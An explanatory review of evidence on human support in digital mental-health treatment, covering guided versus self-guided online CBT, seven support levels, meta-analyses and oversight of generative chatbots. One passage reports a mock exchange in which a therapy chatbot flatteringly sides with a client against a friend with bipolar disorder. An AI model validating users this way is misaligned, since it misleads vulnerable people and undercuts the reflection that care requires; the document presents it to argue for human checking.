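# How much human involvement automated psychological support needs to be safe and effective

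## Digital psychological treatment and the two jobs a human can do in it

Digital psychological treatment is psychological help that people receive through a website, an app or a chatbot. Most of it is for depression and anxiety, and much of it draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which people learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change the habits that keep their symptoms going. It is appealing because therapists are scarce and expensive, waiting lists are long, and some people are ashamed to ask for help in person. Some programs include a therapist who writes to the user every week, while others have no human support.

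Researchers have long asked whether online self-help courses need professional support and, if so, how much. To address this, *Implementation of Internet-based preventive interventions for depression and anxiety* (Donker, van Straten and colleagues, 2009) describes a planned trial of the same course with and without a coach.

The question of human involvement now extends beyond the clinic, because people also turn to chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 ever use AI chatbots for emotional support or advice. The share is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports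 on a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 63% of those users had told nobody. That definition includes people who asked a single question as well as those who relied on a chatbot for months. Still, a parent or doctor who does not know about the conversations cannot help with them or notice when one goes wrong.

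### What the user meets

The best-studied form is internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT), a structured course of lessons and exercises. *A RCT of a Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Treatment for Three Anxiety Disorders* (Johnston, Titov and colleagues, 2011) tested a typical course of eight online lessons over ten weeks. The first lesson explains what anxiety is and how its symptoms feed one another. Later lessons teach users to challenge anxious thoughts, calm physical symptoms and face feared situations in graded steps, and the last helps them plan how to prevent relapse. Each lesson recaps earlier skills, introduces a new one, shows illustrated characters practising it, and ends with homework. Automated emails remind users to continue. Courses for depression are similar. The course tested in *Internet Treatment for Depression* (Titov, Andrews and colleagues, 2010) had six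 lessons and weekly homework over eight weeks.

Users also fill in symptom scales. The most common one for depression is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about problems such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27, with higher scores indicating more severe symptoms. Clinicians often treat a score of 10 or more as a sign of likely depression. The ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so the scale serves as a rough safety check as well as a measure of progress.

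A scripted chatbot delivers the same kind of material through conversation. Deprexis, the twelve-week depression program in *The EVIDENT-trial*, is more like a course than a chatbot, but it illustrates the principle. Its modules are simulated dialogues in which the program explains an idea, offers an exercise, asks for feedback, and chooses the next passage based on the user's answer. Two users may therefore take different routes, but the program's designers wrote every sentence that either of them can read. Scripts of this sort go back to ELIZA, the earliest chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s from keyword rules and stock phrases. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, quote Weizenbaum's warning that brief exchanges with ELIZA "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

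A generative chatbot composes each reply during the conversation rather than choosing from prewritten ones. It uses a language model, a system that produces text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Scult and two of the paper's four other authors work at Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with clinicians and has built a generative chatbot that its clients use between therapy sessions. Psychologists wrote the chatbot's standing instructions, which give it the role of a coach and bar it from diagnosing, recommending medication, guiding work on trauma or handling a crisis. In those cases it refers the client to their therapist and other appropriate resources.

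Scult and colleagues illustrate good coaching with a mock conversation. A simulated student complains of a heavy course load, then admits that any grade below an A feels like complete failure. The program points out the all-or-nothing pattern and asks the student to consider what a B would mean. When the student brings up their parents' expectations, the program suggests discussing them with the therapist. The exchange resembles what a CBT lesson teaches, but the program's replies respond to what this student said, and no one had read them before they appeared on the screen.

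### Guidance and oversight

Guidance is human help to the user during a digital treatment. For example, a coach might send every user an encouraging message each Monday. The coach may know how many lessons each person has finished, but never looks at what the program tells them. If the program gives someone bad advice, the coach won't see it and will send the usual message the following Monday.

Oversight is human checking of the system itself, including its outputs, alerts and overall performance. For example, a psychologist at the company might read transcripts, mark poor replies and report them to the engineers. Users never hear from this psychologist and may not know the job exists, so a user who becomes discouraged after the second lesson gets no help from the psychologist.

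Another mock conversation in Scult and colleagues' paper shows why encouragement cannot replace checking. A simulated client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The program agrees that the friend is behaving badly, suggests keeping a distance, and tells the client that "protecting yourself is the right call." An automated evaluator rated the replies unacceptable because they took the client's side instead of helping the client reflect. A real client might well have been pleased with the conversation and reported no problem to a coach, so someone has to read the exchange or build a check that flags it. In human oversight, a person may review each output (a human in the loop), or people may review flagged cases, samples and overall performance (a human on the loop).

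One person can do both jobs. At Grow Therapy, the client's own therapist can read the coaching conversations, gets an alert when the program pauses one for safety, and can switch the tool off. Other arrangements monitor only the patient, though they look like oversight of the program. The guided version of deprexis, for example, gives coaches a secure email system and a screen that tracks each participant's symptoms and use of the program. Coaches can see when someone is getting worse, which is valuable, but the screen does not help them check what the program writes.

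Trials also contain human work that fits neither description. In the anxiety trial, Johnston and colleagues turned away applicants with very severe depression scores or frequent suicidal thoughts, then interviewed all the others by telephone before treatment began. Titov supervised the staff every week, partly to make sure that the coach did not drift into therapy. A "low-contact" treatment in a trial can therefore depend on a good deal of human judgement that would be missing if a company just put the same course online.

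The distinction between these two jobs matters most when researchers apply evidence from courses to generative chatbots. Authors can check a fixed lesson once, before release, and every later user reads the checked version. Trials that compare such a course with and without a coach measure the value of guidance, but not how much checking a program needs when it writes something new for each user.

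### Seven levels of support

"Guided" and "self-guided" are coarse labels, and researchers have used them inconsistently. Clinicians and researchers agreed on a finer scheme, with seven levels, for comparing trials of iCBT for depression. The examples below show the same hypothetical six-lesson course at each level.

| Level | What the user receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No support | The program alone | The user gets a login and works through the lessons without contact |
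| Technical support | Human help with the software only | A help desk resets a forgotten password |
| Automated support | Messages that the program generates | An email arrives after a missed week, with praise for the lessons already finished |
| Support on demand | Human help if the user requests it | A user stuck on an exercise writes to a counsellor, who otherwise stays out of the course |
| Minimal coaching | Human encouragement to keep going | A coach phones for ten minutes a week and urges the user to start the next lesson |
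| Full coaching | Brief, fairly standard feedback without deep discussion of therapy | A coach reads the homework and requests more detail in one answer |
| Therapeutic support | Structured, individual clinical guidance, mostly from licensed therapists | A psychologist helps the user apply an exercise to a quarrel at work |

A treatment that combines several kinds of support is classified at the level of the most intensive one. The labels describe the kind of help better than the amount. For example, "minimal coaching" means weekly ten-minute calls in some trials and two short calls, at the start and end of treatment, in others.

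The support in *Prevention of depression and anxiety in adolescents* comes close to full coaching. Coaches answered each assignment by email within three working days, praised good work, cleared up misunderstandings about the exercises and prompted people who had sent nothing. They were not meant to give individual advice on coping with depression or anxiety.

Johnston and colleagues separated coaching from therapeutic support unusually carefully. The coach and the clinician followed the same basic script of praise, reminders and reassurance, and both aimed for about ten minutes per participant per week. When a participant raised a clinical question, the coach could only point to the relevant part of the course, while the clinician could discuss the problem, help the participant practise and suggest additional skills. But the coach was a registered psychologist, and only one person served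 in each role, so the trial compares what two professionals were allowed to do and does not show how an untrained volunteer would perform.

The term "self-guided" needs similar care. *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults with depressive symptoms* (Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, 2024) defines it as treatment without support related to the therapeutic content. This definition covers the first five levels of the table, including minimal coaching. Of the 111 self-guided treatment comparisons in the review, 35 involved human encouragement such as weekly calls, and only 40 offered no support of any kind. Evidence that self-guided treatment works is therefore not always evidence that people manage alone.

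All seven levels describe help to the user, not whether anyone checks the system. A generative chatbot with a large team of reviewers but no coach could therefore be at the same level as a course that sends automatic reminders.

### How trials measure the difference

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to treatments at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, including in ways the researchers did not measure, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. For example, Titov and colleagues randomised 141 people with major depression to a course with a clinician, the same course with a technician, or delayed treatment.

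In a waiting-list control, participants get the course only after the comparison ends. In a usual-care control, they receive whatever they would have received anyway, such as a doctor's appointment or medication. Other trials give the control group something that takes similar time and attention but lacks the supposed active ingredient. A treatment tends to look stronger beside a waiting list than beside an active alternative. The most direct way to learn what a coach adds is to give everyone the same program and randomise only the coaching.

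Researchers express the gap between groups as an effect size. The version in most of this literature is Hedges' g:

g = (average score in the control group − average score in the treated group) ÷ spread of scores

The spread is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, and g includes a small correction for trials with few participants. If the treated group finishes at 10 points on the PHQ-9, the control group finishes at 13, and the standard deviation is 6, then g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the same standard deviation, a g of 0.2 would be a little over one PHQ-9 point, which few patients would notice but which could matter across a large population.

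An average symptom score doesn't show how many people got better. Researchers say a person has responded if their score fell by at least half, so a drop from 16 to 8 is a response but a drop from 16 to 9 is not. They often compare response rates between groups using a risk ratio. If 40% of people respond in one group and 25% in another, the ratio is 40 divided by 25, or 1.6.

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate as a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval for the difference between two treatments includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. This does not show that the treatments are equal, since the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. To address this problem, researchers running a non-inferiority trial, such as Titov and colleagues, set a margin in advance and test whether the cheaper option is worse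 by more than that margin.

A meta-analysis pools trials of the same comparison and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Few trials compare two levels of support directly, so a network meta-analysis also compares them indirectly, through a condition both have been tested against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full coaching beats a waiting list by 0.6 and no support beats a waiting list by 0.4. Subtraction gives an indirect estimate that coaching beats no support by 0.2. If trials comparing the two directly find a difference of 0.1, the network meta-analysis averages both estimates, weighted by their precision. The indirect estimate usually gets less weight because it includes the uncertainty of both comparisons used to calculate it. If it had half the weight of the direct estimate, the combined figure would be about 0.13.

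The subtraction is valid only if the two sets of trials are similar in everything else that affects the outcome. Randomizing people within each trial does not ensure this, because the trials themselves were not randomly assigned to levels of support. If the coaching trials interviewed every applicant by telephone while the no-support trials recruited through an anonymous website, the indirect estimate of the coach's effect would include some of the interview's effect. Researchers check for this problem by comparing the kinds of participants in each set of trials and testing whether direct and indirect estimates disagree.

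## What a human guide adds to symptom relief

The researchers who agreed on the seven levels of support used them to sort 141 randomised trials of iCBT for depression, with 32,197 participants, and compared the levels with usual care and with each other in a network meta-analysis. Therapeutic support had the largest effect over usual care (g = 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.55). Full coaching followed at 0.31 (0.20 to 0.43). Automated support, which needs no person, was almost identical at 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48). Technical support came last at 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.33), so a course with only a help desk may do no better than usual care.

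If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, therapeutic support lowers the average score by about 2.5 points more than usual care does, full coaching by about 1.9 and technical support by about 0.9. Replacing a coach who gives brief standard feedback with a therapist who gives individual advice would then lower the average score by about another two-thirds of a point.

Only two of the 21 pairwise comparisons between the seven levels are statistically significant. Therapeutic support beat minimal coaching by 0.19 (0.03 to 0.35) and technical support by 0.27 (0.08 to 0.45). Even if all seven levels worked equally well, 21 tests would produce about one significant result on average. The advantage over technical support is harder to dismiss as chance because its interval is well above zero. But the network shows no significant difference between therapeutic support and no support,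 the most useful comparison for a service deciding whether to hire anyone.

Fifty-eight trials also measured symptoms between three and twelve months after randomisation. Therapeutic support still ranked first, at 0.33 over usual care (0.19 to 0.46), but technical support rose from last to second, at 0.23 (0.01 to 0.45). The only significant difference between levels was that therapeutic support outperformed support on demand, by 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47). The researchers suggest that people with only technical help may struggle at first and later find their own ways of coping. Chance explains the change in rank just as well, because the estimate for technical support rose by only 0.08, far less than the width of its interval, and the later estimate comes from fewer trials.

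### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking depends heavily on indirect evidence. No trial in the network compared therapeutic support with full coaching, so the gap of 0.11 between the top two levels comes entirely from subtracting one set of results from another. No trial compared full coaching with no support either, so that difference is also indirect. Where trials compared two levels directly, the pooled results showed no significant difference for any pair.

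Trials with different designs also gave conflicting results, which makes the subtraction less reliable. The researchers' overall test of agreement gave a value of 110, when consistent evidence would have put it near 32. They also compared the direct and indirect evidence for each pair of levels and found no particular pair in conflict. That is only mildly reassuring, because many pairs have few direct trials or none, and a check with so little data can miss a real conflict. The disagreement is somewhere in the network, but nobody can say where or which levels it favours. This makes the order of closely spaced levels much less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. It affects the finding that online courses beat a waiting list less, since trials have compared every level directly with a waiting list.

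Results also varied widely among trials of the same comparison. The standard deviation of their true effects was about 0.22, twice the gap between therapeutic support and full coaching. A service that chose a good course with a coach could easily get better results than one with a mediocre course and a therapist.

The therapist's lead is also in doubt because the best trials have not confirmed it. The researchers rated 57 trials at high risk of bias and had some concerns about another 39. When they kept only the 45 at low risk, all levels did about equally well, and automated support ranked first with an effect of 0.66 (0.40 to 0.92). The weaker trials may have exaggerated the benefit of a therapist, or 45 trials may be too few to detect differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between seven levels.

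The trials have not shown that software is better, either. Only 12 treatment groups in the network received automated support, so the low-risk estimate comes from at most 12 groups. The effect rises from 0.30 to 0.66 when the weaker trials are excluded, so it is probably unstable.

A single unusual trial can also change the ranking. The researchers excluded effects of 2.0 or more from their main analysis, which is reasonable because effects that large are implausible. When they put the outlying trial back, the no-support level rose to second place at 0.33, behind therapeutic support at 0.41. The differences between levels were also smaller in trials where staff had contact with participants before treatment began. Therapeutic support has the best average in most versions of the analysis, but the evidence is too weak to rank the other six levels.

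### Guided against self-guided treatment

In *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021) addressed the simpler question of whether guidance of any kind helps, using individual patients' records instead of the averages that trials publish. They found 42 eligible trials, obtained data from 39 and analysed 8,107 people from 36. Individual records let researchers convert scores from different depression scales to the PHQ-9, keep people with missing final scores in the analysis, and examine which patients benefit most.

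Treatment counted as guided if a professional or a trained layperson helped with its content, and as self-guided otherwise. After treatment, guided patients scored 0.8 PHQ-9 points lower than self-guided patients (0.2 to 1.4), which is less than a one-step change in the answer to one of the nine questions. Compared with usual care, guided treatment lowered scores by 1.7 points and self-guided treatment by 0.9. A guide therefore roughly doubled a small advantage over usual care.

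Only five trials randomised people between guided and self-guided versions. Guidance came out ahead by 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.6, which agrees with the network estimate but can't establish a benefit by itself. Karyotaki and colleagues found no sign of the inconsistency that affects the 141-trial network, which makes it more reasonable to add the indirect evidence. In every trial of this kind, however, participants know whether they have a guide and rate their own symptoms, so some of the 0.8 points could come from wanting to please a person who has been kind to them.

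The difference did not last. Six months after randomisation, guided patients scored 0.1 points lower than self-guided patients (0.6 lower to 0.3 higher), and at twelve months the estimated difference was zero (0.4 lower to 0.5 higher). The twelve-month interval suggests that any average benefit by then was probably less than half a point. However, only eight trials supplied data at each follow-up, so the fading could partly reflect which trials continued to collect data.

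The results are compatible with self-guided patients catching up, guided patients losing some of their early gains, or all groups converging as people recover. At six months both versions still beat usual care by about one point, but by twelve months the advantage was about half a point and the intervals reached zero. Karyotaki and colleagues conclude that both versions still outperform usual care after a year, which is somewhat stronger than those intervals support.

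A temporary benefit can still be worth paying for. Someone who feels better in week nine instead of month six gains several better months, and may keep a job or a relationship that would otherwise have suffered. But a service that justifies its coaches by claiming they improve long-term recovery from depression would have little evidence for that claim.

### How many people to guide for one extra responder

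Response rates express the benefit in people instead of points. Overall, 48% of guided patients and 37% of self-guided patients responded. Guiding 100 people would then produce 11 extra responders:

100 ÷ (48 − 37) ≈ 9 people guided for each extra responder

The other eight either respond without the guide's help or don't respond even with it. The guide may still help them improve by less than half, or they may value the contact.

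The figure of nine is probably too favourable, because the two percentages do not come from one randomised comparison. Most trials had a guided group or a self-guided group but not both, so the 48% and the 37% come from largely different sets of trials, with different courses, countries and ways of recruiting. The EVIDENT trial, one of the biggest, gave a guide to people with moderate symptoms but not to those with mild symptoms. Comparing two pooled percentages does not adjust for such differences, whereas a network meta-analysis partly does, by comparing each treated group with the control group in its own trial.

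Guided patients' average PHQ-9 score fell from 13.7 to 7.6, and self-guided patients' fell from 14.2 to 9.2. The final scores differ by 1.6 points, twice the network estimate of 0.8, but half a point of that gap was there before treatment.

The network estimate of a 0.8-point benefit is about 0.15 standard deviations, if final scores have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If scores also follow a bell curve, a benefit of that size would raise the response rate from 37% in the self-guided group to about 43% with guidance. This rough correction implies that about 18 people would need guidance for one more to respond, twice as many as the simple calculation gives. The true number could be well above or below 18 because the interval around 0.8 is wide.

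### Severity matters more than the average

Individual patients differ widely around the 0.8-point average. Karyotaki and colleagues modelled how the benefit of guidance changed with starting severity, age, sex, relationship status and employment. Their method shrinks weak patterns towards zero, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference between patients. Starting severity mattered most by far. The table gives the model's estimates for four invented patients, with 95% credible intervals, which serve the same purpose here as confidence intervals. Positive numbers are PHQ-9 points in favour of the first treatment named.

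| Starting PHQ-9 score | Patient | Guided over self-guided | Self-guided over usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Unemployed woman of 35, not in a relationship | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) | 1.1 (0.1 to 2.2) |
| 14 | Employed woman of 41, not in a relationship | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.7) | 0.9 (0.2 to 1.7) |
| 10 | Employed man of 55, in a relationship | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.2) | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) |
| 8 | Man of 65, in a relationship, other employment status | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.1) | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.4) |

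The course itself gives all four patients about one point over usual care. The guide adds almost nothing for the two men with milder symptoms, but about twice as much as the course does for the woman with the most severe ones. This suggests that people with severe depression lose the most by going without a guide, though the model gives no reason to think that self-guided treatment fails them.

Karyotaki and colleagues conclude that guidance helps people whose depression scores start above 9 points and makes little difference below that. But a patient who starts at 10 gains only 0.2 points from a guide, so the benefit does not rise sharply at that threshold. The evidence also does not rule out a worthwhile benefit for mild depression, because the interval for a man who starts at 8 extends to 1.1 points in favour of guidance, which is more than the average benefit across all patients.

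Part of the pattern could be arithmetic, since a person who starts at 7 has far fewer points to lose than a person who starts at 25. Response rates partly avoid this problem because they measure improvement relative to the starting score, and they also show a larger benefit from guidance for more severe depression. Among people with moderate depression, 46% responded with guidance and 39% without it. For moderately severe depression, the rates were 55% and 40%.

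Karyotaki and colleagues give the difference between 55% and 40% as 13 points in both the published article and the accepted manuscript, but it is 15. Rounding to whole numbers could change the difference by one point at most, so one of the three figures is presumably wrong. The journal's listed corrections cover only an author's surname and a typo in the abstract. A gap of 13 or 15 points is about twice the gap for moderate depression, and would mean guiding seven or eight people for each extra responder, compared with about 14 in the moderate group. These percentages are also pooled, so the contrast between the groups is more useful than the exact numbers.

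A review of 31 meta-analyses, covering digital treatments for a range of mental health problems, counted how often human support made a significant difference. In people with raised symptoms, treatment with support was better in 12 of 21 comparisons and worse in none. In samples that included people with few or no symptoms, it was better in 10 of 24 and worse in 4. The count doesn't reflect the size of each effect, and most of the meta-analyses were of low or medium quality, so the review is only modest further evidence that human support helps.

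Factors other than severity might also matter. Karyotaki and colleagues lacked data on how long people had been depressed, how many earlier episodes they had had, and what other conditions they had, all of which a clinician would want to know before deciding who needs a guide. More recently, *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence* (Ciharova, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2026) applies individual-patient analysis to online treatment for depression during pregnancy and after birth, when the course of illness and the demands on people's time are different.

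### Beyond depression

The evidence on guidance is cleaner for eating disorders than for depression. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (Linardon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten trials that randomised people to guided or unguided self-help, giving 12 direct comparisons. The guides helped people with obstacles, explained the material and kept them motivated, but did not run the treatment as a therapist would. Some trials recruited people with a diagnosis, mostly of binge-eating disorder, and others people with symptoms or strong concerns about their weight.

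Guidance improved symptoms by g = 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39), a small effect that varied no more between trials than chance would produce. The estimate was the same in the five comparisons at low risk of bias (0.26, 0.11 to 0.41), whereas in the depression network the differences between levels faded in the better trials. Patients without a guide also had 44% lower odds of having completely stopped binge eating or purging. If half of the guided patients had stopped, for example, about 36% of the unguided ones would have.

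The pooled studies cover self-help books and CD-ROMs as well as websites and apps, so the result concerns guided self-help in general. Linardon and colleagues could analyse only the period immediately after treatment, so it is unknown whether the benefit of guidance fades in eating disorders. In depression, the benefit was largest at that point.

For anxiety disorders, Linardon and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis in which guided online programs outperformed unguided ones by 0.16 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.28), close to the 0.15 implied by the depression data. Across these three areas, a guide adds roughly 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations to the effect of the same kind of program.

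A single trial can easily miss an effect this small, or even show the reverse. Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, randomised 82 Swedish adults to a five-week course with a therapist, the same course without one, or a waiting list. The therapists were psychology students who answered messages within 36 hours on weekdays. On the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale scored from 0 to 21, the effect over the waiting list was slightly larger without a therapist (1.07) than with one (0.90).

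The starting scores are evidence against that reading. The effect sizes compare only the final scores, which were 7.0 for the unguided group and 7.3 for the guided group, but the unguided group started at 12.0 and the guided group at 13.9. Guided participants therefore improved by 6.7 points and unguided participants by 5.0. Only the guided group improved significantly more than the waiting list on sleep, depression and tolerance of uncertainty. Wahlund and colleagues designed the trial to compare each version with the waiting list, and with fewer than 30 people per group it was too small to settle which version was better. It does show that a short self-guided course can produce a large improvement over waiting, at least in people staff have first interviewed by telephone.

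The broadest analysis, *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025), pooled 168 trials with 22,144 adults, all with a diagnosis confirmed by interview. Each effect in the table compares treatment with a waiting list, usual care or another inactive control.

| Disorder | Guided: g (95% interval) | Self-guided: g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
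| Depression | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.78) | 0.72 (0.45 to 0.98) |
| Insomnia | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.29) | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Social anxiety | 0.88 (0.70 to 1.06) | 0.72 (0.37 to 1.06) |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.77 (0.48 to 1.06) | 0.59 (0.13 to 1.05) |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.80 (0.35 to 1.25) | 0.79 (−0.63 to 2.22) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 (0.34 to 1.00) | 0.19 (−0.35 to 0.74) |
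| Panic disorder | 1.12 (0.83 to 1.41) | Too few trials |
| Specific phobias | 1.11 (0.19 to 2.04) | Too few trials |

After adjusting for differences such as the type of therapy, control group and year, Harrer and colleagues found that guided treatment was better by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. This result is weaker evidence about guidance than the direct comparisons it seems to contradict, because it mostly compares guided treatment in some trials with self-guided treatment in others. For example, self-guided treatment looks better for depression in the table because of the choice of control group. When Harrer and colleagues kept only trials with usual-care controls, the effects were 0.38 without guidance and 0.37 with it.

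Guidance added more than the other estimates here suggest in two trials that each compared a depression program, with and without a guide, against a waiting list. Deprexis had an effect of 0.65 alone and 1.13 with a guide, a gap of 0.48. Selfapy, another German program, had effects of 1.25 and 1.52, a gap of 0.27. Two trials are too few to show that these gaps are typical, but they make it unlikely that a guide adds only 0.05. Harrer and colleagues add that many "unguided" programs sent automated encouragement and that every patient had been through a diagnostic interview, both of which could narrow the gap.

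Insomnia seems to be the disorder that people manage best without a guide. Compared with usual care, self-guided treatment had an effect size of 0.90 and guided treatment 0.83. Two unguided insomnia programs that doctors can prescribe had similar results, with pooled effect sizes of 1.14 in six trials of Somryst and 0.95 in five trials of SleepioRx. Few of the insomnia trials were at low risk of bias, but the effects are large enough that the treatment would still be useful even if they are considerably exaggerated.

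Going without a guide looks riskiest for post-traumatic stress disorder. The self-guided effect was only 0.19, and its interval includes both no benefit and a benefit as large as that of guided treatment. This estimate comes from three comparisons, so the gap between guided and self-guided treatment may shrink as more trials appear. For now, services offering online trauma treatment have good evidence for the guided version but very little for the self-guided one.

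## Which human contact matters, and what software can replace

A service that offers human support has to choose what kind. Suppose a clinic offers an online depression course to 1,000 people a year. Its staff could interview everyone by telephone before the first lesson, write to everyone each week, or answer only those who ask for help. The clinic could employ psychologists, train volunteers, or leave the encouragement to the software. These options differ greatly in workload, so the clinic needs to know which of them affect the results.

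### Contact before treatment

Many trials of online courses start with a conversation between the participant and staff, such as a screening call or a diagnostic interview. In the 141-trial network for depression, no level of support was significantly better than another across the 104 trials that had this initial contact. Across the 38 trials without it, therapeutic support beat the other levels by between 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) and 0.68 (0.35 to 1.02). The paper suggests that a short call at the start may reduce the need for intensive support later. That would save staff time, because one call is much shorter than ten weeks of messaging.

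Their figures only partly fit that explanation. If a call could stand in for a therapist, unsupported courses should do better in trials that began with one. In trials without initial contact, the estimates imply that unsupported courses beat usual care by about 0.34. In trials with it, the effects of all seven levels of support lay between about 0.19 and 0.38, so unsupported courses did at most slightly better. The effects were more similar in these trials mainly because therapeutic support had a much smaller effect (0.38) than in trials without initial contact (0.71).

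A screening call is unlikely to halve the value of a therapist. The two sets of trials probably differed in other ways, such as who volunteered or what the control group received. A research team might have called people first because its patients were sicker, or because its clinic had staff to spare.

Staff also usually hold the interview before randomisation, so the control group gets it too. Any comfort or motivation from the interview itself then improves both groups' results, so it doesn't show up in the difference between them. The trial's effect size reflects the interview only if the interview changes how much people benefit from the course.

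In *Human contact in internet-based interventions for depression*, Krieger, Bur and colleagues (2023) found a more consistent pattern across 56 trials with 13,335 patients. They counted a diagnostic interview as contact before treatment and guidance as contact during treatment.

| Human contact | Effect over control (95% interval) | Average share of the course completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 41% |
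| Before treatment only | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.63) | 62% |
| During treatment only | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 62% |
| Before and during treatment | 0.57 (0.44 to 0.71) | 66% |

At face value, one interview has as much effect as weeks of guidance, and guidance adds only 0.09 once people have had an interview. But none of the 56 trials randomised people to different degrees of contact, and 44 of them raised some concerns about bias or had a high risk of it. Krieger and colleagues also grouped trials without an interview together with trials that did not report whether there was one. In their pairwise comparisons, the only statistically significant difference was between having both kinds of contact and having neither.

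An interview also changes who enters a trial. People who never answer the telephone drop out before randomisation, and staff turn away people the course does not suit. Study dropout rates are consistent with this. About 36% of patients missed the final assessment in trials with no contact and 33% in trials with guidance only, compared with 17% in trials with an interview only and 19% in trials with an interview followed by guidance. Interviews may have made people more committed, or they may have removed the least committed people before randomisation.

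Randomising the interview can separate these explanations. Bur, Krieger and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing the context of support of web-based self-help in individuals*, did so with 316 adults who had mild to moderate depressive symptoms and used an online problem-solving program. They tested four additions to the program: a human guide, a diagnostic interview, an online module to build motivation, and automated emails. *Treatment expectations and depressive symptoms in an internet-based intervention for depression*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that the additions made 16 combinations, from none to all four. In this factorial design, every participant contributes to the test of every addition, so one trial can replace four separate ones.

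Guidance made symptoms fall faster and raised adherence, although the advantage had disappeared by follow-up. The interview, the motivational module and the emails had no effect on either. Bur and colleagues did not use the interview to screen participants, as is usual, so they tested only the effect of the conversation. Participants who had an interview but no guide did worse than those who had both, only a guide, or neither. Krieger and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt they were getting the inferior treatment.

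Krieger and colleagues summarise two other randomised tests. In a program for social anxiety, an interview did not reduce anxiety any further, but it affected adherence, depression and general distress. In a program for alcohol misuse, it did not improve drinking outcomes, possibly because the clinic's staff were in touch with all the participants anyway.

These randomised results are stronger evidence than the comparisons between trials, so a service should not expect an opening interview to replace guidance. The interview is still useful for finding people who are suicidal or need a different treatment, and this screening may explain much of why trials that use it get better results. Bur and colleagues excluded people with severe depression, for whom a first conversation might matter more.

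### Scheduled help and help on request

A clinic can save staff time by giving guidance only when users ask for it. *Man vs. machine* (2022), a meta-analysis by Koelen, Vonk and colleagues, covers 31 trials (6,215 participants) that directly compared types of online guidance for mental disorders. Regular guidance did not reduce symptoms significantly more than optional guidance, but it multiplied the odds of adhering to treatment by 1.89. If, for example, 40% of users would complete a course with optional guidance, about 56% would with regular guidance.

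*The Influence of Three Modes of Human Support on Attrition and Adherence* (Renfrew, Morton and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier review, from 2017, with a different finding on symptoms. That review covered 19 trials and examined seven features of human support, including the helper's expertise and the intensity of the contact. Only scheduling was associated with significantly better outcomes. This is weak evidence that scheduling improves symptoms, because with 19 trials, only a few could test each feature. The evidence for regular contact mainly concerns adherence.

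Trials of help on request may also be a poor test of the help itself, because few people use it. Seven treatment groups in the depression network could request help, but only one of those trials reported how many participants did, and it was 7%. With uptake that low, the group's average result mostly reflects the course alone. Krieger and colleagues suggest that just knowing someone is available could motivate people, and they recommend testing that.

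Therapists can monitor every patient even when support is optional. At the clinic in *Examining the Utility of a Sleep Resource*, patients who score 10 or more on the anxiety or depression scale choose between weekly messages and optional support. Those with lower scores get optional support automatically. Therapists examine every patient's weekly questionnaire, and they contact a patient on optional support if the answers raise a safety concern, such as a rise of five points or more. Optional support saves the clinic the time it takes to write routine messages.

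### The helper's training

In *Man vs. machine*, treatments were no more effective when the counsellors were more highly qualified. Leung, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes*, found 13 trials in which the guide was a peer, technician, research assistant or other layperson. They did not count students training for a mental health profession as laypeople. Three of the trials compared lay guides with clinicians on the same program. The table gives average scores after treatment, and lower scores are better.

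| Condition and scale | Clinician | Non-clinician | No guide or delayed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (Yale-Brown scale, 0 to 40) | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.3 (no guide) |
| Generalised anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 11.3 (delayed) |
| Depression (Beck inventory, 0 to 63) | 14.6 | 15.3 | 26.2 (delayed) |

Clinicians did slightly better in all three trials, by a pooled 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17). Leung and colleagues conclude that guides help regardless of their qualifications. But the published interval is probably too narrow, because the three results happened to be very similar. The two guided groups had only 243 people in total, and a conventional calculation from the group sizes gives a range of roughly −0.17 to 0.33. The trials could easily have missed an advantage for clinicians of about 0.15, which is as large as the average benefit of having a guide for depression.

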